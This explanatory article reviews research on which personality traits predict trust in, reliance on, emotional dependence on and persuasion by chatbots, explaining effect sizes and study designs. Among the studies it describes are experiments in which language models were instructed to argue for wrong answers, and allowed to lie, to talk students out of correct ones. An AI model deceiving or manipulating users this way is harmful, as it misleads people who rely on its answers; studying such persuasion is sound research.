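# Which personality traits predict who is most influenced by conversational AI

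## What counts as being influenced by a chatbot, and how are the traits measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. People use them to look things up, draft letters and talk through decisions, and some use them for company. Users differ a good deal in how they judge the replies. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (Melbourne Business School, 2025) reports that 66% of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

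Psychologists have looked to personality and social life to explain why some people are more susceptible than others, meaning that they change more under the same influence. Four characteristics come up often: extraversion, need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought), loneliness, and attachment style (how people feel and behave in close relationships). Whether any of them predicts susceptibility depends on the kind of change, because "influence" covers several outcomes that are not always correlated.

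### Trust, reliance, emotional dependence and persuasion

Trust is a user's belief that a chatbot is competent, honest or well-meaning. Someone can trust a chatbot's medical knowledge without ever asking it a medical question. Reliance means acting on a chatbot's output, for instance by adopting its answer or not checking it. A student who pastes a chatbot's summary into an essay unread is relying on it. Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when it is unavailable, as when a user cannot settle at night because the service is down. Persuasion is a change in belief, confidence or behaviour caused by talking with a chatbot, as when a conversation leaves someone less sure that nuclear power is dangerous.

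A user's high trust in a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot deserves it. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that users often trust a chatbot because it is fluent and friendly, without any record of its accuracy, so they distinguish trust from trustworthiness.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, treats trust as the user's subjective perception and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automated systems in general and found that the correlation across people between trust and reliance, which they call dependence, was quite low on average. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.) When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

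The gap between reported trust and behavior can be wide with chatbots too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. They still followed its advice 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 after the experiment. The fifth question was the one each student felt least sure about, so they had little to lose by giving way.

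Convenience and embarrassment probably account for some of this. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They still relied on AI, despite doubting it, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "I use it way more than I probably should," one said. The interviews help explain the pattern, but eight are too few to show how common it is.

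The system's design also matters. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested two interfaces for answering questions about scholarly papers. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the language model more edited its text less (a correlation of 0.57). With an interface that showed claims beside their evidence, trust and editing were not significantly correlated.

Reliance is also easy to mismeasure, because a user who gives the same answer as a chatbot may have already believed it. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each student's answer before the conversation and having the assistant argue against that answer in the final conversation. A student who then switches to the assistant's answer has both changed her mind and acted on its output, so persuasion and reliance coincide in that experiment. In other settings, either can occur without the other. A driver can follow a chatbot's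 route while doubting it, and a voter can form a new opinion during a conversation but never act on it.

Emotional dependence differs from heavy use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, describes people who turn to a chatbot as a companion, often out of loneliness. One of them wrote, "With the chatbot though, I felt loved and cared for." The paper also describes people who compulsively ask open-ended questions until their other responsibilities suffer. They return for the endless supply of answers and may feel little for the chatbot.

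### Four predictors and their questionnaires

Extraversion is one of the Big Five, the standard set of personality dimensions. *Personality Traits and Technology* (2025) describes it in terms of sociability, assertiveness and emotional expressiveness. The other four are agreeableness (kindness and trust), conscientiousness (organisation and reliability), neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) and openness (curiosity and a taste for novelty). Respondents rate how well short statements describe them. A typical statement for extraversion, paraphrased, is that the respondent is talkative and enjoys being around people.

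Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty built the original questionnaire from statements that university faculty and assembly-line workers answered differently. Most researchers now use an 18-item version, which *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) shortened to six items. High scorers tend to agree, for example, that they prefer a hard, important intellectual task to a fairly important one that takes little thought. Scores correlate with intelligence and openness, but they measure how much people enjoy thinking rather than how well they do it. Need for cognition is unrelated to loneliness and sociability, so its apparent effects are unlikely to be due to those traits, or theirs to it.

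Loneliness is the felt gap between the social connection a person wants and what they have, so the number of friends someone has doesn't determine whether they are lonely. Researchers usually measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* describes the 20-item version, in which respondents rate each statement from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores on nine items that express the opposite of loneliness, then add up the answers. Many studies instead use three items, which *Impact of Loneliness and Social Support on Acute Health Service Use* lists as how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated.

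Loneliness scores can depend on which version of the scale a study used. The eight-item form in *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation* includes the reverse-scored statement "I am an outgoing person". This is close to an extraversion item, so introverts will score as somewhat lonelier on this form whether or not they feel lonely.

The idea of attachment style comes from John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that research on adults commonly uses two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is a lasting fear of rejection or abandonment that drives a strong wish for closeness and reassurance. A typical questionnaire item is about worrying that a partner will leave. Attachment avoidance is a lasting discomfort with closeness and with depending on others. Someone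 high in avoidance may prefer not to show people how they feel. People low on both dimensions are securely attached. A person can also be high on both, wanting closeness but backing away from it.

These characteristics differ in how stable they are. Extraversion is a personality trait, and long-term research has found that such traits are both stable and changeable over a lifetime. *Personality Stability and Change* extended that research with data on 178,503 people. Need for cognition is also considered a stable trait, but people's willingness to think hard varies from moment to moment. *Measuring Motivation for Cognitive Effort as State* pairs the usual questionnaire with items about preferring complex problems "right now". Attachment dimensions form early and can shift with later relationships.

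Loneliness can follow a house move or a bereavement and lift when circumstances improve, yet over the long run people's rank on loneliness is about as stable as their rank on personality traits. In *Understanding Loneliness in Adolescence*, scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.47 in one sample and between 0.63 and 0.71 in another. General questionnaire scores only partly reflect momentary loneliness. Among the healthy participants in *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, the questionnaire score correlated at 0.47 with average loneliness reported during daily life. A month of using a chatbot is unlikely to turn an introvert into an extravert, but it could well make someone more or less lonely. Loneliness may therefore be a result of chatbot use as well as a predictor of its effects.

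### Predictors and moderators

A trait can go along with using or liking chatbots without making their influence any stronger. Suppose researchers recruit introverts and extraverts and assign half of each group at random to a plain chatbot and half to one that flatters. Afterwards everyone rates their trust in the chatbot from 0 to 100. These averages are invented:

| | Plain chatbot | Flattering chatbot | Added by flattery |
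|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Extraverts | 50 | 65 | 15 |

Extraverts trust both chatbots more than introverts do, by 10 points, so extraversion predicts trust. But flattery adds 15 points in both groups, so extraverts are no more susceptible to it than introverts. If extraverts' trust in the flattering chatbot were 80 instead of 65, flattery would add 30 points for them and still 15 for introverts. Extraversion would then be a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size of an effect.

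Only moderation shows susceptibility, because susceptibility is how much a person changes in response to the chatbot. The 10-point gap was present without any flattery, perhaps because extraverts trust most things a little more, including their neighbours. A survey that finds extraverts fonder of chatbots in effect fills only one column of the table, and more data of the same kind can't fill the other. Even a trait that is a true moderator may not be the cause, because researchers can assign the chatbot at random but not the personality. Something that tends to accompany extraversion might be responsible instead.

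*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for people recovering from a breakup, tested whether attachment anxiety and avoidance changed the size of the treatment effect. The researchers had named both as possible moderators in advance. Neither had a statistically significant moderating effect (p = .165 for anxiety and .664 for avoidance). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if none existed, and by convention researchers look for one below .05. These results are weak evidence of no difference, since moderators are harder to detect than overall effects. A very short questionnaire can make them harder still to detect. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cite unpublished work in which a two-item measure of need for cognition missed a moderating effect that longer versions reliably found.

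Jones and colleagues compared each student's answer before and after a conversation with a chatbot, so a trait associated with larger changes in their data is relevant to susceptibility. But they had no matching group who reconsidered their answers without a chatbot, and some students in such a group would have changed their answers anyway.

### How to read the numbers

Most results on traits come in one of three forms, all of which use the standard deviation (SD), a unit for how far a score lies from the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

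A standardised coefficient, usually written β, is the expected difference in the outcome, in SDs, between people who differ by one SD on the predictor but are alike on everything else in the analysis. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in a chatbot's competence predicted reliance on its advice with a β of 0.209. Because the outcome was a yes-or-no decision, the coefficient refers to an underlying leaning towards one answer. Someone one SD above average in trust would be expected to lean about a fifth of an SD further than average, which on a bell curve is about the 58th percentile instead of the 50th. A difference of that size is detectable in a large group but nearly useless for predicting what one person will do.

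Studies can also report the effect in percentage points per SD. Jones and colleagues found that the assistant's success rate fell by 3.9 points for each SD of need for cognition. If it persuades 70% of people with average scores, it should persuade roughly 66% of those one SD above average and 74% of those one SD below. At a 70% success rate, the SD of a yes-or-no outcome is about 46 points, so a 3.9-point change is equivalent to a standardised effect (β) of a little under 0.09 in size.

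Other results are correlations from one-time surveys. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and about a third for the 0.57 in *PaperTrail*. If lonely people report more emotional dependence on chatbots, loneliness may have led to the dependence, long evenings with a chatbot may have replaced time with friends, or a divorce may have caused both. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single survey, however many people answer it.

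### User, situation and system

A conversation depends on the chatbot as well as the user, and traits are only part of what the user brings. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, July 2026) adapts the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory that people develop within nested surroundings. The user and a chatbot that has adapted to that user are at the centre. The immediate setting (text or voice, tool or companion) and its links with home, school and work surround them. The company's decisions about prices, rules and model updates are further out, followed by the surrounding culture. The outermost layer is time, including the number of previous conversations.

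Fabes and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gently objects to a user's plan. Person A is young and at ease with AI, uses the chatbot for research, and has had 800 exchanges with it. A takes the objection as a fair reality check and trusts the chatbot more. Person B is older and lonely, has read alarming news coverage, and has had 80 exchanges with a companion chatbot on a free plan. B takes a similar objection as cold rejection and trusts the chatbot less.

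Anxious attachment might explain why a user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, but so might isolation or an update that suddenly changed the chatbot's manner. Distress after 18 exchanges also probably means something different from distress after 800.

A and B differ in age, loneliness, purpose, payment plan, news diet and history all at once, so the example can't show which difference mattered. Fabes and colleagues call the framework descriptive, and it doesn't estimate how much each layer contributes. It is also hard to disprove, because nearly everything in it may depend on everything else. It works better as a checklist for reading experiments. A ten-minute laboratory chat, as they point out, involves almost no shared history, so a trait that makes no difference there could still matter after several hundred conversations.

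## Do extraversion and the other Big Five traits predict trust in chatbots?

Extraversion has prompted two opposite predictions. The first is that extraverts may trust chatbots sooner, because they enjoy conversation and a chatbot offers it at any hour. People also carry social habits over to machines. In experiments that Fabes and colleagues review, users were polite to polite computers and favoured computers on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment. Someone who warms quickly to strangers might therefore do the same with a chatbot.

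Introverts might find it easier to talk to a chatbot than to people. Scientific American's *How introverted or extroverted you are may influence how you use AI* gives the example of an introvert whose idea is clear in their head but comes out badly in conversation. With a chatbot, they can try out incomplete or contradictory thoughts before sharing the idea with anyone.

The related social compensation hypothesis holds that people who find face-to-face contact hard turn to online contact because it puts less pressure on them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, doubted that this would extend to trusting chatbots, because a chatbot's workings are opaque, its answers can be wrong, and socially anxious people dislike unpredictability. In their survey of 153 Chinese middle-school pupils, the relation between social anxiety and trust depended on the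 pupils' age. Social anxiety differs from introversion, however, since many introverts are comfortable with people and simply want to see less of them.

Both predictions could be right. Introverts could use chatbots more because it is easy, while extraverts give them higher ratings.

### Extraversion in surveys and experiments

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Tingjun Deng and colleagues surveyed 784 people in China about how often they used it and measured their extraversion, openness and conscientiousness. *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models* (Petrova, 2026) reports that only extraversion was linked to use directly, rather than through respondents' confidence with the program or its effect on their image. Extraverts said they used ChatGPT more often. They also tended to think that mastering it would impress their peers, a motive that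 was probably stronger when the program was new than it is now. Everyone in the sample had already tried ChatGPT, so the survey missed anyone who distrusted it too much to start.

The link with extraversion is weaker in surveys of attitudes towards AI. *GAAIS-J*, a paper on the Japanese version of a standard questionnaire, found a correlation of 0.087 between extraversion and positive attitudes, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Extraversion had no significant relation to negative attitudes. In *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Przyborowska surveyed 429 university students of foreign languages and also found that extraverts were more positive about AI.

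A person's attitude to AI in general may differ from their trust in a chatbot they have just talked to. *Personalized to Persuade* measured 407 UK adults' trust in a chatbot after a conversation with it. The questionnaire measured emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on the chatbot) and competent trust (believing it is capable) separately. Extraversion did not significantly predict either.

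The largest experiment suggests that whether extraversion predicts trust in a chatbot depends on how the chatbot talks. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, measured the extraversion of 1,000 UK adults. Each participant then spent three to five minutes discussing a motion on a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with an assistant built on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to behave as an extravert or an introvert, and to argue for or against the motion. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

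Average trust was almost the same for the extraverted assistant (3.42) and the introverted one (3.37). Introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted assistant equally, but introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extraverts did (coefficient 0.19, p = .004). The paper labels this coefficient as a correlation, but its confidence interval, from 0.06 to 0.32, is too wide for a correlation among roughly 500 people. It is more likely a slope, which would mean that trust in the introverted assistant rose by about a fifth of a point for each extra point of extraversion.

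Extraversion is therefore a weak predictor of trust at best. In the studies that found a link, extraverts trusted chatbots more. This only partly counts against the second prediction, which was mainly about who turns to chatbots rather than who believes them.

### The other four traits

Agreeableness and conscientiousness predict trust and positive attitudes towards AI better than extraversion does. The first column of this table shows simple correlations with positive attitudes. The other two show standardised coefficients for trust in the assistant, adjusted for the other traits, AI literacy and how often people use chatbots.

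| | Positive attitudes (*GAAIS-J*) | Emotional trust (*Personalized to Persuade*) | Competent trust (*Personalized to Persuade*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.087 | not significant | not significant |
| Agreeableness | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.302 | 0.209 | 0.193 |
| Openness | 0.302 | not significant | not significant |
| Neuroticism | −0.172 | not significant | not significant |

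Agreeableness has the most consistent record. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* surveyed 639 people, 316 in the UK and 323 in an Arab sample. Respondents read scenarios that varied, for instance, in whether the AI was already widely used and accepted. The researchers tested whether the Big Five, need for cognition and locus of control (how far people feel in charge of what happens to them) predicted acceptance of AI (its perceived personal and social benefits) and fear of it (concern about ethics and risks). Agreeable people had more favourable attitudes in both samples.

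A correlation between agreeableness and trust in chatbots is unsurprising. Psychologists count trustfulness as part of agreeableness, so a questionnaire on agreeableness already partly measures readiness to trust. Agreeable people may also give kinder ratings to whatever a survey asks about. These explanations don't make the correlation false, but they do make it less informative about chatbots in particular.

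The findings on conscientiousness conflict. Besides the results in the table, Przyborowska found more positive attitudes to AI among conscientious students, while conscientious people in some other samples were warier of it. The Chinese survey Petrova describes found no significant direct link between conscientiousness and use, although her title suggests hesitation. It did find a positive indirect link, in which conscientious people felt more confident operating ChatGPT and confident people used it more. The researchers suggested that factual errors in early versions might have put off methodical users. If so, the trait's effect would depend on how reliable people think chatbots are, and results from 2023 and 2026 could differ for that reason alone.

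*Personality, identity, and Artificial Intelligence* (Matthews and Bliuc, 2026) is an agenda for future research, with no data of its own, and it doesn't single out openness or neuroticism. Matthews and Bliuc ask which personality factors lead people to hand important decisions to AI or to treat it as a friend, and they call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time. Some researchers nevertheless describe openness and neuroticism as moderators of people's responses to chatbots, and Fabes and colleagues state this as a finding and credit it to Matthews and Bliuc.

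*Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots* did test for moderation, checking whether each trait changed how people rated different coaching chatbots. The more extraverted or conscientious respondents were, the more they favoured a directive chatbot, both in expecting it to help their performance and in feeling that it shared their view of the task. Openness also changed some ratings, but agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) did not. With five traits and several kinds of rating, though, a few significant results could arise by chance.

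Neuroticism appears to predict a different response to AI among people who use chatbots for company. In *GAAIS-J*, people high in neuroticism were less positive about AI. But PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes research in which more neurotic users felt greater intimacy with their AI companions, as did more open users. One participant said, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in." These results are compatible because nervous people who dislike AI are unlikely to use companion apps, so research on users of these apps will mostly include the nervous people who found them comforting.

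### How large is the typical effect?

Reviewers have not found one stable figure for how strongly personality predicts trust in AI. *Is trust in artificial intelligence systems related to user personality* (2022) reviewed 58 empirical studies and found significant relationships between personality and trust, but also several unexplored areas. Researchers knew much more about how personality relates to trust than about how to design a system for a given personality. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), treats the user as one of three sources of trust, along with the AI and the context in which they interact.

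Studies of robots and other technology go back further than studies of chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) found that the relation between personality and acceptance of robots varied greatly by trait, and also varied with the task, the region, and the age and gender mix of the sample. An average across all these conditions would be a poor guide to any one of them. *How Big Five Personality Traits affect Information and Communication Technology Use* (Joshi, Das and Sekar) pooled 48 studies of technology use and also divided them into subgroups to look for such differences.

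For chatbots and generative AI, the statistically significant values in the table are roughly between 0.1 and 0.3 in size, apart from 0.087 for extraversion in the Japanese survey. Suppose we pick two people at random and guess that the one with the higher trait score also has the higher trust score. We would be right half the time if there were no correlation, about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, and about 60% with 0.3. For extraversion in the Japanese survey, we would be right about 53% of the time.

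*Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence* reports a larger effect. The researchers sorted about 500 people into three groups by personality profile. Profile accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust in generative AI, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. Average trust was 4.98 in the most trusting group and 2.96 in the least. A profile combines several traits, so it should predict trust better than any one of them. But the differences between profiles depended on experience. Among people with little experience of generative AI, two of the three profiles did not differ significantly in trust.

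Experience also mattered in its own right in that study, with trust averaging 5.16 among experienced users and 3.52 among the others. In *Personalized to Persuade*, how often people used chatbots also predicted both kinds of trust, with a coefficient of about 0.25, higher than for any of the Big Five traits. Frequent use may build trust, or trusting people may use chatbots more.

### Does matching a chatbot's personality to the user's raise its influence?

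A trait that barely predicts trust could still be useful to a persuader. If introverts respond best to a quiet chatbot and extraverts to a lively one, matching the chatbot to each user would increase its influence, even if both groups initially trusted chatbots equally. The idea comes from research on similarity-attraction, the tendency of people to like others who resemble them. Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee found early evidence that people also prefer computer personalities like their own.

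Language models made it easier to tailor messages to personality, because one instruction can produce a different version for each kind of reader. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported several studies in which messages that a language model had tailored to readers' psychological traits were more effective than untailored ones, particularly for openness and extraversion. Almog Simchon and colleagues found a similar advantage for AI-written political advertisements that matched the reader's personality, but the effects were small. Readers in these studies could not question or argue with the messages, so the results show less about conversations, where a chatbot can answer the user's actual objections whatever their personality.

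A good test of whether chatbots work better when their personality matches the user's needs to include introverted and extraverted users and chatbots, in every combination. An extraverted advertisement for a music festival might work better than a quiet one even on introverts, because a lively tone suits a festival. Researchers who tested it only on extraverts would mistake this for a benefit of matching. Researchers therefore assign the chatbot's style at random and test whether its effect depends on the user's personality.

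Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, ran three experiments, each with about 100 people. Participants talked to two versions of a chatbot and rated their affiliation with each by answering questions such as whether they felt similar to it, enjoyed the conversation and would chat again. In one experiment, more extraverted participants felt closer to an extraverted version (a correlation of 0.28), but extraversion made no difference to how participants felt about an introverted version (0.02). In another experiment, anxious people felt closer than others did to a chatbot that wrote anxiously, although participants as a whole preferred the calm one.

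In the third experiment, the researchers gave one chatbot the participant's own scores on all five traits and another the exact reverse. Someone with the highest score for openness would talk to one very open chatbot and one very closed one. Participants felt 0.57 standard deviations closer to the chatbot with their own profile. According to Scientific American, 64% of them felt more engaged with it.

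Some of the preference for similar chatbots may be a preference for kind and organised ones. Most people describe themselves as fairly kind and organised, so a chatbot with the opposite profile will usually be unkind and careless. In the experiment on extraversion, participants filled in the personality questionnaire after the conversations, so talking to an extraverted chatbot could have led some of them to rate themselves as more extraverted. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people's views of their own personality moved towards the personality of the AI they had been talking to.

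Another study supports matching a chatbot's personality to the user's. Smit Desai and Hasibur Rahman had 150 people spend ten minutes planning a trip to New York City with one of three versions of ChatGPT, whose Big Five traits the researchers could adjust (Northeastern Global News, 2026). The participants preferred traits similar to their own, but they also preferred neutral ones. If most people like moderate chatbots, a company has less to gain from measuring each user's personality.

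Eder and colleagues, who measured extraversion before the conversation, found almost the opposite of Castiello and colleagues. The user's extraversion mattered only with the introverted assistant, which introverts liked less than extraverts did and rated as less competent, less warm and less satisfying. The experiments differ in many ways that could explain this. For example, Eder's participants debated a set topic with one assistant, whereas Castiello's chatted freely with two and could compare them. In both experiments, extraverts rated one of the chatbots higher than introverts did, and neither lower. That looks more like a slight general friendliness among extraverts than a preference for chatbots with similar personalities. Earlier research on matching people's and robots' personalities also had mixed results, according to Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues in *Birds of a Feather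 Flock Together*.

Eder and colleagues also measured whether people changed their minds, by asking them four questions about their topic before and after the discussion. The extraverted assistant moved their opinions by an average of 0.198 points and the introverted one by 0.200, and matching the assistant's personality to the user's made no significant difference. The researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect a small effect of about 0.2 SDs, so they could have missed a much smaller benefit of matching.

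Participants trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinion (standardised coefficient 0.218), but sharing their personality did not increase trust (−0.069). Yet they changed their own opinions more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, even though they trusted it less. This makes sense, since the opinions of people who already agree with an assistant have less room to change.

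### Tailoring to something other than personality

A chatbot can also tailor its manner or examples to the user without knowing their personality. *Personalized to Persuade* tested two ways of doing so, using a fictional city considering a flood-barrier project. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks and decided whether to approve that budget. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, the assistant was warm, with emojis and remarks such as "Great question". For others, it was contextualised, meaning it explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The rest got both treatments or neither.

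The plain assistant did the most to lower people's confidence in the experts. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while the assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, and that the analogies lengthened its answers by about 21 words without adding anything about the budget. When they took length and readability into account, neither warmth nor contextualisation alone had a significant effect. It is therefore uncertain whether tailoring made the assistant less persuasive, but there was no sign that it made it more persuasive.

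Larger studies have had similar results. *Personalized to Persuade* cites a political-persuasion experiment with 77,000 participants in which personalisation was ineffective. It also describes a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues that shows how easily personalisation can be overrated. In three of them, chatbots adapted to participants' stated political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a comparison group without personalised answers, the advantage was no longer significant.

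Francesco Salvi and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they had people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had its opponent's demographic details, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81.7% higher than a human debater's. Some of that difference may come from GPT-4's general debating skill rather than its use of those details.

Jacob Teeny and Matz argue that the large null results occurred because researchers tailored messages to the wrong things. People who don't care much about their age or occupation have no reason to be moved by a message that mentions it. They argue that tailoring to personality and moral values should work better. The objection is reasonable, and the 77,000-person experiment can't settle it if the tailoring there relied on opinions and demographics. Eder and colleagues tested the idea more directly by using a personality trait, and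 found that matching did not increase persuasion. However, their experiment covered only extraversion and no more than five minutes of conversation.

Adapting to a person's passing state may be more promising than adapting to a stable trait, and it doesn't require a personality test. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had a chatbot argue against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals, compared with 12 of 46 without them. The sample was very small, and the chatbot's instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the signals themselves may not have caused the difference.

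### Which outcomes were behaviour?

Most Big Five results concern what people say about chatbots. The Japanese, UK and Arab surveys measured attitudes, and the experiments by Castiello and colleagues measured a feeling of closeness. Deng and colleagues asked about use, but relied on respondents' own reports of how often they logged in.

Eder and colleagues directly measured one behaviour, the number of turns in each conversation. People took slightly more turns with the extraverted assistant (6.25 on average) than with the introverted one (5.68), whether or not its personality matched theirs. Wei and colleagues describe other experiments in which chatbots asked people to donate to charity. Changing the chatbot's personality or emotional language changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change whether they donated.

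*Personalized to Persuade* offers the best comparison because it measured trust, persuasion and a decision in the same people. No Big Five trait predicted how far the assistant lowered participants' confidence in the experts. The researchers counted participants as relying on the assistant if they turned against the budget after the conversation. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved it did so, depending on the version of the assistant. The decision concerned an imaginary city, and no money was at stake.

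Agreeable participants reported more trust in the assistant but were less likely to follow its advice (a coefficient of −0.142, p = .032). The researchers suggest that they held to the experts' advice. Agreeable participants could agree with either the experts or the assistant, and the experts' advice came first. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the analysis tested five traits against four outcomes, and about one in twenty such tests will reach significance by chance. If it holds up, anyone using a trust questionnaire to predict influence would expect agreeable people to be the most influenced by this assistant, when they followed its advice less than others did.

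## Are people who enjoy hard thinking harder for a chatbot to persuade?

Need for cognition is more directly connected to persuasion than extraversion or agreeableness is, because it measures how willingly someone works through an argument. The main theory on the subject predicts that bad arguments will persuade people who enjoy hard thinking less than they persuade others, but that good arguments will persuade them more.

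### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who devised the original need for cognition questionnaire, also developed the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of how messages change minds. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises the model's two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on cues such as the source's credibility or the feelings a message arouses. Chatbot replies are full of such cues, because they are fluent and confident and arrive within seconds, whether or not they are correct.

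Which route people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think the message through. If a chatbot argues for switching pension funds, a woman is more likely to examine its reasons when her own pension is at stake, but she also needs time and some grasp of fees and returns. People who score high in need for cognition are more motivated to think, so they may examine the reasons even when they have little at stake, but they don't necessarily know more about fees.

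A simple formula shows what follows. It is a simplification for illustration, since the model itself is verbal. Let A be how far a message would move someone who judged only its arguments, and C how far it would move someone who responded only to cues. If a person gives the arguments a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the message moves that person by wA + (1 − w)C. Suppose people low in need for cognition have a w of 0.2 and people high in it have a w of 0.8. The cues are worth 15 points of opinion change, strong arguments 30 and weak arguments nothing:

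| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| High need for cognition | 3 | 27 | 15 |

People who score high on enjoyment of hard thinking move 9 points less than low scorers when the arguments are weak and 9 points more when they are strong. A researcher who averaged over both would find no difference, and one who tested only weak arguments would conclude that enjoying hard thinking makes people harder to persuade.

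In this model, an argument is strong if people find it convincing when they examine it, even if it is unsound. Careful thought may therefore make a chatbot's flawed reasoning more persuasive to a reader who can't spot the error. Need for cognition should protect people from false claims only when they can find the flaw.

### Testing persuasion with right and wrong advice

In the experiments where students kept following an assistant that had already been wrong four times, Jones and colleagues tested both correct and incorrect arguments. They wrote 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, many of them counterintuitive. One describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. In a trial run, students got 47% of the questions right,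 slightly worse than guessing.

Participants answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In most groups the advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion (feedback). In the fifth discussion, the model always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the model's answer.

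| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | One they were sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same sample) | One they were sure of, and right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
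| 4 (online adults) | One they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, so one that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. Participants mostly followed the assistant from the first discussion, and became more sceptical only when they learned that it had been wrong.

Experiment 3 was the hardest test for the model because it had to talk students out of correct answers they were, on average, 95% confident in. It succeeded in 42% of conversations. Other students saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer without reasons, and 17% of them switched. The hint also came from an AI, so much of the conversation's extra effect must have come from what the model wrote. Its fluent wording may have contributed as much as its reasoning.

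In Experiment 4, 386 American adults took part online, and some of them acted as advisors in place of GPT-5. Across the five discussions, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven earlier studies and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Those studies used older models, and most concerned politics or health. Puzzles about physics and probability probably favour an advisor that can do the maths. GPT-5 used mathematical arguments in 59% of its conversations, and human advisors used them in 13% of theirs.

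### Did participants respond to the quality of the arguments?

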